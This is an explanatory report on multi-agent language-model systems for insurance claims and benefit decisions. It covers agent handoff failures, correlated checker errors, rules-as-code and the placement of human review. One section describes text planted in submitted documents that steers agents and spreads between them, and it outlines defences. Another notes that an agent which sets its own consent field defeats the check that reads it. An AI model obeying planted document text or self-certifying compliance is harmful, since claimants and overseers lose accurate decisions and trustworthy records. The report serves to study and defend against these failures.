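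Some results favour teams. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), teams of ten small Qwen3.8-27B agents beat five GPT-5.6-Sol agents at the same price on four of eight tasks. But the method keeps the best of several attempts, so something has to identify the best one. A proof checker can do that in mathematics, but an insurer has no equivalent for a disputed claim, and if it had one, it could use it to decide the claim. Whether a team helps can also depend on the model. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) found that on mathematics problems a three-agent team of gpt-oss-120b beat a single agent of the same model, while a team of gemma-4-31B-it did significantly worse than a single gemma-4-31B-it agent.

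None of these comparisons used insurance claims or benefit cases, and most used small or older models. They still give an insurer reason to ask any vendor of a seven-agent system how well a single agent does on the same files at the same cost.

### How one claim can go wrong between agents

In the medical claim from *InsClaimBench*, the insurer owed 7,000 yuan even though the treatment fell in the waiting period, because it followed an accident. Suppose five agents handled that claim: a planner, an extraction agent, a coverage agent, a payout agent and a checker.

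**The planner omits a check.** Someone else had already paid 10,000 yuan of the bill. If the planner doesn't assign an agent to check for other compensation, the payout agent starts from 22,000 yuan instead of 12,000. It applies the formula correctly but gets 17,000, which is 10,000 too much. A checker that works from the planner's task list will miss the error because every task on the list is complete.

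When several agents share a decision, one agent's error can reach the others as an established fact. For example, an extraction agent might misread a blurred digit and record a treatment as the day before the policy began. The other agents receive the date with no sign that the original was hard to read, and the coverage agent refuses the claim. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026), which deals with insurance workflows, proposes feeding the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words into a Bayesian network, which represents how the stages depend on each other. This could help if the model gave the misread digit a low probability, but probably not if it gave it a high one.

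**A summary drops the exception.** The extraction agent writes that the treatment took place during the waiting period but leaves out the accident that makes the claim valid. The coverage agent refuses the claim, even though everything in the summary is true. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists "data gap" and "signal corruption" among four kinds of failed handoff. The missing accident would be a data gap, and the misread date would be signal corruption.

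**The checker defers to the proposer.** The checker receives a draft refusal with fluent reasons and passes it. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), models asked to pick the best of several candidate answers disproportionately picked the earlier ones. A checker that sees only one draft may be even more inclined to accept it. Agents can also talk each other out of a correct answer. In a forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

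**Each agent treats the document as if another had verified it.** An accident report might belong to a different person. The extraction agent copies it, the coverage agent relies on the extraction, and the checker confirms that the coverage finding fits the extracted facts, but no agent compares the name on the report with the name on the policy. The same forecasting study describes a chain that ended in a confident probability even though no later stage had checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

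Larger groups may make such gaps more likely, though the evidence is thin. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), one model's query rate fell from 47.8% in groups of two to 17.6% in groups of ten. But that model also became worse at producing valid output, so reliance on the other agents may not explain the drop. Another model still had a query rate of 96% in groups of ten.

### A classification of team failures

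*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to classify such failures. It covers seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents, studied on more than 200 tasks, mostly in programming and mathematics. Six experts read the traces, or full logs of what the agents wrote and did, and recorded what went wrong.

The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* developed its categories from 150 traces and then built a dataset of more than 1,600, which a language model labelled. Agreement between annotators was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

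The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | On the medical claim |
|---|---|---|
| System design | The tasks, roles or instructions are faulty | The planner has no instruction to ask about other compensation |
| Misalignment between agents | Agents withhold, lose or misunderstand information | The summary omits the accident |
| Task verification | Checks are missing, incomplete or wrong | The checker passes the refusal |

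The claims examples are illustrations and do not come from the dataset. One failure can belong to several categories, since a missing check may result from a bad instruction.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that better models alone will not remove all of these failures, because good organisation also matters. That is plausible for a planner with an incomplete task list, but the traces came from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 generation, and a stronger model might well notice the missing tasks.

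The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. The frequency of each failure in programming traces is weak evidence of how often it would occur in claims decisions, and a catalogue of failures can't show whether a single agent would have avoided them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer taxonomy of failed messages, has a similar limit because it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

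### When the checker makes the same mistake

Adding a checker may reduce most of these failures, but how much it helps depends on how many of the first agent's errors it catches.

Suppose the first agent errs in 5% of cases and the checker misses 10% of those errors. Then 0.5% of cases (0.05 × 0.10) are still wrong after the check. If the checker instead repeats 60% of the first agent's errors, 3% of cases are still wrong. In 10,000 claims, that is 300 wrong decisions rather than 50.

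A checker can also object to correct drafts. If it overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, it creates 190 new errors. With the better checker, the total then falls from 500 wrong decisions to 240. With the checker that repeats 60% of the mistakes, it falls only to 490, so the insurer has paid for a second agent and has just 10 fewer wrong decisions. If the checker sends its objections to a person instead of overturning the draft, the 190 cases become extra reviews.

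Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

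The study's 60% is how often both models chose the same wrong answer, counting only questions that both got wrong. The 60% in the calculation is instead the checker's miss rate, which also depends on how often the checker is wrong when the first agent is wrong. If a checker erred on 70% of the first agent's mistakes and chose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it would repeat 42% of the first agent's mistakes, and 2.1% of all cases would remain wrong. When a question has only two answers, such as whether to pay or refuse, two agents that are both wrong always agree. An insurer should therefore measure how often both agents fail on the same claim.

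The same paper also tested models on 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, a task closer to assessing a person's file. The models' deviations from the human ratings were again strongly correlated.

Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

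*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that all of them missed the same 16 of 480 questions in one test and the same 6 of 200 in another, about 3% each time. With so few shared failures, the true rates could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. A system that can only choose among these models' answers can't have an error rate lower than the rate at which they all fail. Average correlations between pairs of models understated how often all of them failed at once.

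Correlation also limits the value of adding more answers. If N answers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different small models that made rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and by this formula, adding more could not raise that to 1.7.

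### What would make the second look more independent?

The simplest change is to have a different model do the checking. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced each answer. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, the models were still more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models.

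How much another model helps varies a great deal by task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the error patterns of a Claude model and a Gemini model over 62 tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 on 568 forecasting questions. The versions and measures may differ, but an insurer can't assume that two models make independent errors just because they are different brands. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) suggests treating the errors of checkers from the same model family as highly correlated, or even identical, until measurements show otherwise.

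A different model may also be weaker. In a preliminary test of 13 mixed teams, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that those with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the strong model.

Running the same checker again catches fewer errors than it would if the checks were independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each error its own chance of being missed, rather than giving the checker a single miss rate, because the checker can hardly detect some errors. Suppose a checker misses 60% of errors overall. If every error has a 60% chance of being missed each time, three checks reduce wrong decisions from 5% of cases to about 1.1%. But if the checker always misses half of the errors and misses the other half 20% of the time, three checks leave about 2.5%. The paper concludes that a checker needs testing on the first agent's own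 errors. A checker that catches every error a tester invents may still miss those the first agent tends to make.

Giving a checker different evidence can help more than using a different model. On the medical claim, a checker that receives only the summary cannot find out about the accident, however capable it is, but one that opens the hospital's letter can. If the letter is illegible, a second model will also be guessing, and it is more useful to get the date from the hospital. Similarly, a weather agent adds most when it consults records that the claimant did not supply.

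But evidence helps only if the agents use it. In another test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, each agent held part of the evidence and the group had to combine it. The debating agents scored worse than random guessing among four options. An insurer that restricts each agent's access for privacy should check that the facts still reach the agent that needs them.

A check that uses no language model avoids a model's biases. For example, code that compares the treatment date with the start of the policy is unaffected by how well a refusal is written. But if the code takes the treatment date from the extraction agent, as the other agents do, any error in that date will carry over into the check. The check therefore needs a date from another source, such as the hospital's billing record.

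### Text inside submitted documents

Claimants, doctors and repair firms write most of what a claims system reads. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents as text, and it does not reliably distinguish between them. Text in a document can therefore influence what an agent does, whether someone planted it to do so or it is merely irrelevant. *The Six Sigma Agent* reports "context pollution", in which distracting material corrupts an agent's reasoning, as one of four recurring agent failures.

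A claimant's misleading sentence can influence more than one agent. If the extraction agent repeats the sentence in its summary, the coverage agent receives it from another agent and may have no sign that it came from the claimant.

Builders can reduce the risk by separating data from instructions. They can label submitted text as material to assess, keep the label when the text passes between agents, and, where the task allows, have the extraction agent pass on only defined fields, such as a date and an amount. The separation is imperfect because the model still has to read the document, and a field can contain a false amount. The fields can also leave out an exception that affects the decision, so the coverage agent may still need the original document.

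Restricting agents' permissions limits the damage when the separation fails. An agent that reads documents should not be able to approve a payment, change a policy record or open other people's files. If a document misleads an agent restricted in this way, the result is a wrong fact in one claim, which a later check may still catch.

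## Which steps belong in fixed rules rather than a language model?

Code can compare a treatment date with the start of a policy in one line, and it can handle much of the rest of a claim too. Determining how much it can handle requires separating four kinds of step: reading the evidence, applying a precise rule, calculating an amount, and judging an open term such as "reasonable".

### Four kinds of step

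Reading the evidence suits a language model, because payslips, invoices and hospital letters vary too much for ordinary code. Checking precise rules, such as a claim limit of 500 dollars, suits deterministic code. Calculating the payment also suits code, and the models in *InsClaimBench* sometimes got the amount wrong even when they had judged the rules correctly.

Open terms such as "reasonable" care are harder to assign to either rules or a model. Whether a claimant took reasonable care depends on circumstances and values, and a fixed rule can decide it only by replacing "reasonable" with a number that is not in the law or the policy. A model can collect the relevant facts and draft an argument, but a person should normally make the judgment.

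*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to combine language models with rules, assigns language and ambiguity to the model, and whatever an organisation must guarantee, audit or explain to rules. A rule accepts the model's reading of a document only with evidence a program can check, such as a quotation that appears word for word in the document. The catalogue also reports cases in which a model alone did as well as or better than the combination.

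Repeatability is one reason to prefer code for the precise steps. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented spacecraft-certification law. It then failed each of the other seven in all ten repeat runs. By April most of those errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. The change was an improvement, but an insurer that had tested the model in March would have been running something different a month later without knowing it.

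A prompt aimed at the exceptions cut wrongful denials from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which makes a rule engine. The engine scored perfectly on all 225 of their cases, mostly because the correct answers came from the same formal rules it applies. Their evidence about the models' instability is more useful than that score.

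People can also inspect code line by line. A claimant's adviser can find the line that compares income with a limit and argue that the limit is wrong. A tester can try incomes one dollar below and one dollar above the limit. If the line is wrong, one correction fixes every later case, but until then the error affects everyone whose case depends on that line.

### Hard stops in an underwriting prototype

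*Governing the Edge* (Singh and Bhowmick, 2026) describes a multi-agent prototype that decides whether to insure a business's property or vehicles. It has 11 agents and two steps of plain code. Before any agent works out a price, a compliance step applies ten rules. Six are hard stops, which send the application to a person whatever the system's confidence score. One hard stop applies to drivers with two or more major violations in three years. The other four are warnings, which only lower the confidence score.

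In the worked example, a courier firm wants cover for three vans, and its main driver has three major violations. One agent cleans up the application, and another extracts the facts, including the number of violations. Three agents then score the vehicles, the driver and the business, and a fourth combines the scores without seeing any names. A few lines of code compare the three violations with the limit of two and return a hard stop, so the pricing agent never runs. An underwriter receives the broken rule, the evidence and a recommendation to decline. Claude Sonnet, given the same application in a single prompt, missed the problem and quoted a premium of $5,200.

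Singh and Bhowmick used 20 invented applications to compare the prototype with that single prompt and with a chain of the same agents that checked the rules only at the end.

| Type of application | Single prompt | Chain, rules last | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward approval | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Warning | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Hard stop | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
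| Low confidence | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 75% | 30% | 70% |

The prototype caught every hard stop but was slightly less accurate overall than the single prompt, and it took about 40 times as long. It did worse on the warnings and the low-confidence cases, which depended on the judgment of a small local model. The chain also caught all six hard stops but got everything else wrong. A system that stopped every application would get the same result, so a vendor that reports only hard-stop accuracy hasn't shown that its system handles other cases correctly.

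The hard stops work only if the extracted facts are correct. The code takes the number of violations from the application, because the prototype's links to outside databases return random invented data. An applicant who left out a violation would pass. Six correct results out of six are weak evidence that extraction is reliable, since a system that succeeded only 61% of the time would get all six right in about one of every 20 such tests.

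### Glassbox: eligibility as a probability

A hard stop treats each extracted fact as certain. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes a design called Glassbox that accounts for uncertainty in those facts. Before the system handles any cases, experts build a Bayesian network of the conditions for a benefit, with probabilities for how the conditions depend on each other. A language model then reads the case file and suggests a value for each condition. Each suggestion shifts the network's probabilities without fixing them, and the network calculates the probability that the person is eligible.

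In Leonelli's hypothetical case, the model reports with high confidence that an applicant is unemployed, but it also finds weak signs of regular income. The network assigns that combination a low probability, so the model rechecks only the evidence on income, such as bank statements, and finds none. The network then gives a probability of 0.87 that the applicant is eligible, along with a probability for each condition, so the applicant can challenge the result on a particular condition.

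Glassbox is a proposal, with no working system and no measured accuracy. In its example, the overall probability of 0.87 is too high if the law requires all four conditions. The least certain condition, that the applicant received no income, has a probability of 0.83, and the chance of meeting all four cannot be higher than that. Perhaps not all the conditions are required, or the numbers are only illustrative. A real agency would need to know which, and would have to decide how to treat an applicant who has an 87% chance of being eligible.

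The network could also disadvantage honest applicants in unusual situations. It is meant to discount readings that fit badly with the rest of the file, which helps when the model has misread something but hurts the applicant when the reading is true but rare. Leonelli also warns that a badly drawn network would produce orderly but wrong reasoning, which officials might trust more than a model's unexplained answer.

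### Agentic Redux: agents propose and code decides

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) deals with a problem that arises when several agents act on partial information. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each payment is within the budget, but together they exceed it, and neither agent can see the other's payment.

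In Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, each agent can read only its own part of the case and can only propose changes. A central program, called the meta-agent although it need not use a language model, can read the whole case. It computes how the case would look after a proposed change and checks the result against a list of conditions that must always hold. It then approves the change, rejects it or sends it to a person. Each decision adds one entry to a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. Every step is also typed, so the program accepts only proposals in a declared format.

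Sterling built the design for Arizona's rules on paying for drug tests. Arizona pays for up to three detailed tests in 90 days for a patient who has tested clean for more than 90 days, but only one every seven days for a patient who has recently tested positive. In the example, David has a negative detailed test on 23 March. A quick screening test on 26 March finds opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test the same day. The positive screen moves David to the stricter group, so Arizona won't pay for a second detailed test within seven days. A billing agent that still has him in the 90-day group would wrongly treat the new test as covered.

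Sterling gives mathematical proofs of two main properties. The first is that if a case satisfies all the conditions at the start, no sequence of proposals that the program approves can break them, even if the agents are faulty or malicious. The second is that the ledger records every decision exactly once. The proofs assume that the conditions express the real policy, and they do not guarantee that the recorded facts are true. For example, if nobody enters the positive screen, the program will approve the second test. The person who handles escalated cases can also break the conditions, and the first property then no longer holds. Sterling says that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and that he caught errors in earlier versions. The paper gives no error rate on real bills.

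### Correct code, wrong fact

The income test for SNAP, the US food benefit, shows how correct code can accept a wrong fact. USDA's *SNAP* (2026), an agriculture department memo to the states, sets the limits for October 2026 to September 2027. In the 48 mainland states and Washington, D.C., the standard limit on monthly income before deductions is $1,729 for one person and $2,345 for two. Many states allow more, according to *What is the income limit for SNAP*, a guide from the National Council on Aging, and households with an elderly or disabled member face a different test.

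Suppose an applicant earns 1,000 dollars every two weeks. States convert such pay to a monthly figure, and North Carolina does so by multiplying it by 2.15, which gives 2,150 dollars (NCDHHS, *Budgeting New, Changed, Terminated Income*, 2023). An extraction agent records the 1,000 dollars as monthly pay but reads the rest of the payslip correctly. The code then applies the correct limit and formula to a monthly income of 1,000 dollars instead of 2,150.

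| Household | Correct income: 2,150 dollars | Misread income: 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Refused | Approved, about 131 dollars a month |
| Two people | Approved, about 111 dollars a month | Approved, about 387 dollars a month |

These amounts are for a household with no other income and only the standard deductions. The single applicant is wrongly approved, and the state may later demand the money back. The couple is eligible either way, so a test that counted only correct approvals would miss an overpayment of 276 dollars a month. If the code made the opposite mistake and read monthly pay of 1,000 dollars as pay for two weeks, it would refuse a single person who qualifies.

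A range check on the hourly rate could catch the error. If the file shows a 40-hour week, monthly pay of $1,000 works out at about $5.81 an hour, well below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. A quotation check would not catch it because "1,000" does appear on the payslip, and a range check on the monthly amount would not catch it because $1,000 is a plausible monthly wage.

A cross-source check compares the agent's reading with a source the agent did not produce. If the employer reports wages to the state every quarter, a worker who gets 1,000 dollars per payslip should have a reported total of about 6,500 dollars if paid every two weeks and 3,000 if paid monthly. A completeness check tests whether the file covers the period that the rule needs. The Montana DPHHS manual *Prospective Budgeting* requires staff to request the past 30 days of earnings, so a single payslip whose dates span two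 weeks is an incomplete record.

The factor for converting two-weekly pay to monthly income differs between states. New Hampshire uses 2.17, according to *Averaging Income* in the New Hampshire Code of Administrative Rules. Under the standard limit, a single person paid 800 dollars every two weeks qualifies with a factor of 2.15 (1,720 dollars a month) but not with 2.17 (1,736 dollars). A vendor that sold the same code to New Hampshire and a state that uses 2.15 would decide some cases wrongly in one of them.

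### Fixed rules that were wrong at scale

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a wrong rule, whereas in the SNAP example the rule is right but the fact is wrong. From the mid-2010s, the government compared the earnings that benefit recipients reported with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the system divided the annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual earnings in each one.

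Entitlement depended on actual earnings in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefit. The system would spread that income evenly over 26 fortnights and find 1,000 dollars of undeclared income in every fortnight of unemployment. The division is correct, but an annual total doesn't show when someone earned the money. The average was useful as a check against other records that could prompt a question, but the government treated it as the person's actual earnings.

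In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. The government had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, in its 2023 report, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman had accepted that the debts were accurate, based on the information the department held. Checking whether a program calculates correctly can easily miss whether the law allows the calculation.

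Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in 2013. Until August 2015, MiDAS could find claimants guilty of fraud without a staff member deciding the case. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. In other cases, where staff played some part, 44% of the findings were wrong.

According to the claimants in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019), whose allegations a federal appeals court summarised, MiDAS used rules much like Robodebt's. It spread a quarter's earnings evenly across the weeks, then sent a questionnaire to anyone whose reports did not match. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, often because they no longer checked the online account, the system recorded fraud. Handschuh and colleagues insist that a system distinguish between a failed request, an unclear answer and an unknown fact. Under that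 principle, MiDAS would have left the question of fraud open when a claimant did not reply.

Robodebt and MiDAS used conventional software, so they provide no evidence of how often language models err. But any agency that moves rules from a model into code runs the same risk as those systems, because someone has to write the code.

### Can a language model write the rules?

People have written most official rules-as-code so far. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that New Zealand began a programme in 2018, the French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in the programming language Catala, and New South Wales turned its community gaming regulation into code in 2020.

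Writing legal rules as code can expose mistakes in existing systems. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that researchers who coded French family benefits in Catala matched the official simulator and found a rule missing from OpenFisca, an open-source model of taxes and benefits. For French housing benefits, legal analysis and interviews revealed many small choices of interpretation. Comparing outputs might not have revealed them, because two programs can share an interpretation that a court would reject. According to the paper, most such projects check their code against the administration's own program, a calculator or another encoding. In Australia, a check against the government's own program would have confirmed the income averaging.

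Language models could make it much cheaper to turn law and policy into fixed rules. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), models translated tax cases and some of the relevant law into logic programs, without examples to copy. This was the most successful approach for OpenAI's o3, but smaller models solved only a handful of cases with it. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) found that rules a model extracted from policy documents closely matched those written by people, but warned that ambiguous language may produce incomplete or wrong rules. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) turned legal provisions into Python code, which lawyers can inspect and developers can test.

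The most favourable result for fixed rules comes from Simpson and colleagues, whose engine runs rules written by a language model. The engine was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models on 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, an independent test of legal reasoning. Its lead reached 41 percentage points, although some of the largest gaps arose because one model was sensitive to the prompt's format. This is better evidence than the company's own benchmark because the cases came from outside the company.

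Having a model draft a rule, rather than apply it to each claim, lets people examine the draft before it affects anyone. For the SNAP test, they could try incomes of 1,729 and 1,730 dollars, pay received every two weeks, and a household with a disabled member. The person who chooses the test cases should work from the law, because if the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests, both may contain the same misreading.

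### Can a model tell which rules code can check?

Before anyone writes the code, someone has to separate the conditions that code can check from those that need judgment. A duty to disclose "material" conflicts of interest within three business days contains both kinds, since code can count the days but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether four models from three companies could make this distinction across 832 conditions.

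The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, with scores of 0.92 to 0.99 out of 1. On conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator, agreement between pairs of models fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. The models also erred in different directions. GPT-4o was very cautious with these regulatory texts and wrongly called only 1% of the conditions that require judgment checkable. On the rules of a working credit agent, it made that error for 71% of them, and the other three models also made it more often.

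Wrongly sending a condition to code is the dangerous error, because the condition then never reaches anyone who could judge it. Keeping only the conditions that all four models called checkable gave a selection from the regulatory texts that was 97% correct, but it found only about a fifth of the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, seven of the 41 conditions selected this way were wrongly selected.

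For example, one rule forbids the credit agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The agent fills in this field itself, so a check that reads it confirms only the agent's own account, even though the rule looks like a simple lookup. Rhodes therefore proposes a procedure called COVER, which writes the check and tests it before accepting it. The check must read fields that the agent cannot change, respond when those fields change, and give the same result when the record is reworded. In the trial, COVER accepted 20 conditions, of which three were wrong. Its error rate was only slightly lower than unanimity's, and it automated about half as much. Rhodes reports that it fell short of the standard he had set.

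Most of the models are old, only 24 of the credit agent's conditions required judgment, and a language model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory texts. In a smaller test on 53 rules that a person had sorted, the models again disagreed, although all four tended towards caution. Rhodes also considers a harder situation than most insurers face, in which agents meet new rules as they work and nobody is available to sort them. An insurer with a few dozen rules for one type of claim can have its lawyers and claims staff sort them by hand, and this evidence suggests that it should do so.

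### Do rules remove discretion?

The common objection that fixed rules take away an official's freedom to respond to individual applicants usually doesn't apply to precise rules, because the official had no such freedom to begin with. Where the standard SNAP limit applies, a caseworker cannot approve a single applicant with an income of 1,730 dollars out of sympathy, so code that refuses the application takes no discretion away. If the result is unfair, the remedy is to change the limit or add an exception.

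The objection is much stronger when a builder replaces an open term with a precise one to make it easier to code. If a policy requires a claimant to report a loss within a "reasonable" time and the builder writes "14 days", the builder has changed the policy, and the code will refuse someone who reported late because they spent three weeks in hospital. A rule can avoid this by returning a third result besides yes and no. For example, the code could accept any report made within 14 days and send later ones to a person, which would still speed up the easy cases.

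Even the SNAP income test leaves some room for judgment. Under Montana's manual, staff should not rely on the past 30 days of earnings if a person's income has changed or is expected to change. A shop worker whose hours will halve after Christmas may have two genuine payslips that put her over the limit. A program can prompt every applicant to report expected pay changes, but a caseworker has to estimate the new income of anyone who reports one.

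## Where should people review decisions, and does their review work?

Fixed rules leave some steps to people, such as estimating the income of a worker whose hours are about to change. People can also check what the agents and the code have done. At Allianz, a claims professional must approve the result, and in Nevada, a referee must. The protection this gives depends on which cases reach a person, what that person sees and how often they notice a mistake.

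### Five points for review

A deployer can have a person review a case at several points, which catch different errors: when facts in the file conflict, when the system proposes a refusal or reports low confidence, when an approved claim is randomly selected, or when the claimant appeals.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims and owes payment on 9,000 of them. Its system wrongly refuses 450 valid claims and wrongly approves 100 invalid ones, so it refuses 1,350 claims in all and approves 8,650.

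| Review point | Cases a person reads | Wrongful denials among them | Wrongful approvals among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every denial | 1,350 | 450 | 0 |
| Random 5% of approvals | about 430 | 0 | about 5 |
| Appeals by 12% of those refused | 162 | 54 | 0 |

The 12% comes from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. It is the share of refusals that people appealed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The table assumes that people with valid claims appeal as often as people without.

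If people review every denial, they see all 450 wrongly denied claims but none of the wrongful approvals. Random sampling corrects hardly any errors, but it is the only one of the three methods that lets the insurer estimate how many invalid claims it pays. Reviewing only appeals requires the fewest reviews because most people never appeal, but in this example it would leave 396 people with valid claims unpaid.

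How well the other two review points work depends on the system. One sends a case to a person when facts conflict, such as when a hospital letter and an invoice give different treatment dates. This suits human review because code can detect the mismatch, and a person can ring the hospital and judge the answer. However, it misses any error that doesn't create a conflict in the file. The other sends a case to a person when the system's confidence is low, which is easy to set up but misses errors that the system makes confidently.

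### When a review pays for itself

A simple rule can help a deployer choose. Review pays when the probability of an error (*p*), times the reviewer's catch rate (*c*), times the loss from the error (*L*), exceeds the cost of the review (*C*):

*p* × *c* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*c* × *L*)

If a review costs 20 dollars and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, review is worth its cost for a potential 2,000-dollar loss when the chance of error exceeds 20 / (0.7 × 2,000), or about 1.4%. For a 200-dollar loss, the threshold is about 14%. The models in *InsClaimBench* got at least 19% of payout decisions wrong, so a deployer whose system did no better should review claims at both loss levels.

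For a 250-dollar claim like Laura's, the threshold is about 11%. Allianz has a person approve every Nemo payment anyway. Perhaps its reviews cost much less than 20 dollars, Nemo's error rate is high, or Allianz cares about more than the sum in dispute.

The loss from a wrong decision has to include what the claimant loses. An insurer that counts only its own money will treat a wrongful denial as a saving. For someone on benefits, a missed payment can lead to an eviction, and the loss is then much larger than the payment. The downside of review should likewise include the harm to the claimant from waiting.

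Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions, and each wrong reversal also costs 2,000 dollars, the threshold rises from 1.4% to about 2.8%.

A deployer can estimate the error probability from the model's own confidence scores only if those scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 95% of the cases scored at 95% turn out to be right. There is good reason to doubt that they are. In Simpson and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 repeated some errors in every run, so a builder who measured confidence by agreement between runs would have treated those wrong answers as certain.

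In a team of agents, the last agent's confidence may cover only its own step. Suppose the extraction agent gets the facts right 95% of the time, and the coverage agent is right 99% of the time when it has the correct facts. The chance that both are right is about 94%, but the coverage agent may well report 99%.

A sample of past decisions that experts have checked, sorted by type of claim, is a safer source, but it needs to be large. If experts find 6 errors in 300 motor claims, the estimated error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 4.3%. The 1.4% threshold falls inside that range, so the sample is too small to decide whether to review 2,000-dollar claims.

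People should review some decisions regardless of the formula's result. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and a deployer can't escape a legal duty by showing that it costs too much. The formula also favours people with large claims because it leaves most 200-dollar errors unreviewed, even though 200 dollars matters most to people with the least money.

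### Who should decide: three positions

Some argue that a person should decide every case. Green (2021) describes their reasoning in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Officials such as social workers apply general policy to particular people, and their decisions are legitimate partly because they can adapt to each person's circumstances. They can also ask the applicant a question. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* gives this view some support, because its models failed on the child welfare cases that needed a social worker's judgment, which were also the cases where staff would most have wanted help.

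Having a person review every claim delays everyone, including the large majority whose claims are plainly valid. At 20 minutes each, 10,000 claims take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Human decisions also vary, so a claimant's result may depend on who reviews the claim. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged the same 60 outputs of a language-model application and agreed on 83.3% of them. After allowing for chance, their agreement was only 0.359 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those were software tests, not claims, but the claims experts in *InsClaimBench* also sometimes disagreed with each other.

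Another position is that machines may approve claims but not refuse them. The organisation bears most of the cost of a wrongful approval, so reviewers' time is better spent on refusals, and most valid claims go through at once. Hillary Cassel, a Florida state representative, sponsored a bill that would have required human review of every claim denial. According to IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*, it passed the state's House but failed in its Senate. A wrongful approval can still harm the claimant, however, because a benefits agency may demand the money back after the claimant has spent it.

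The boldest position is to automate every decision and give people strong appeal rights. Everyone gets an immediate answer from the same system, and staff can spend on appeals the time they now spend on thousands of routine files. Supporters can cite evidence that human reviewers may make results worse. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, though it adds that these tests don't reflect the full breadth of clinical practice.

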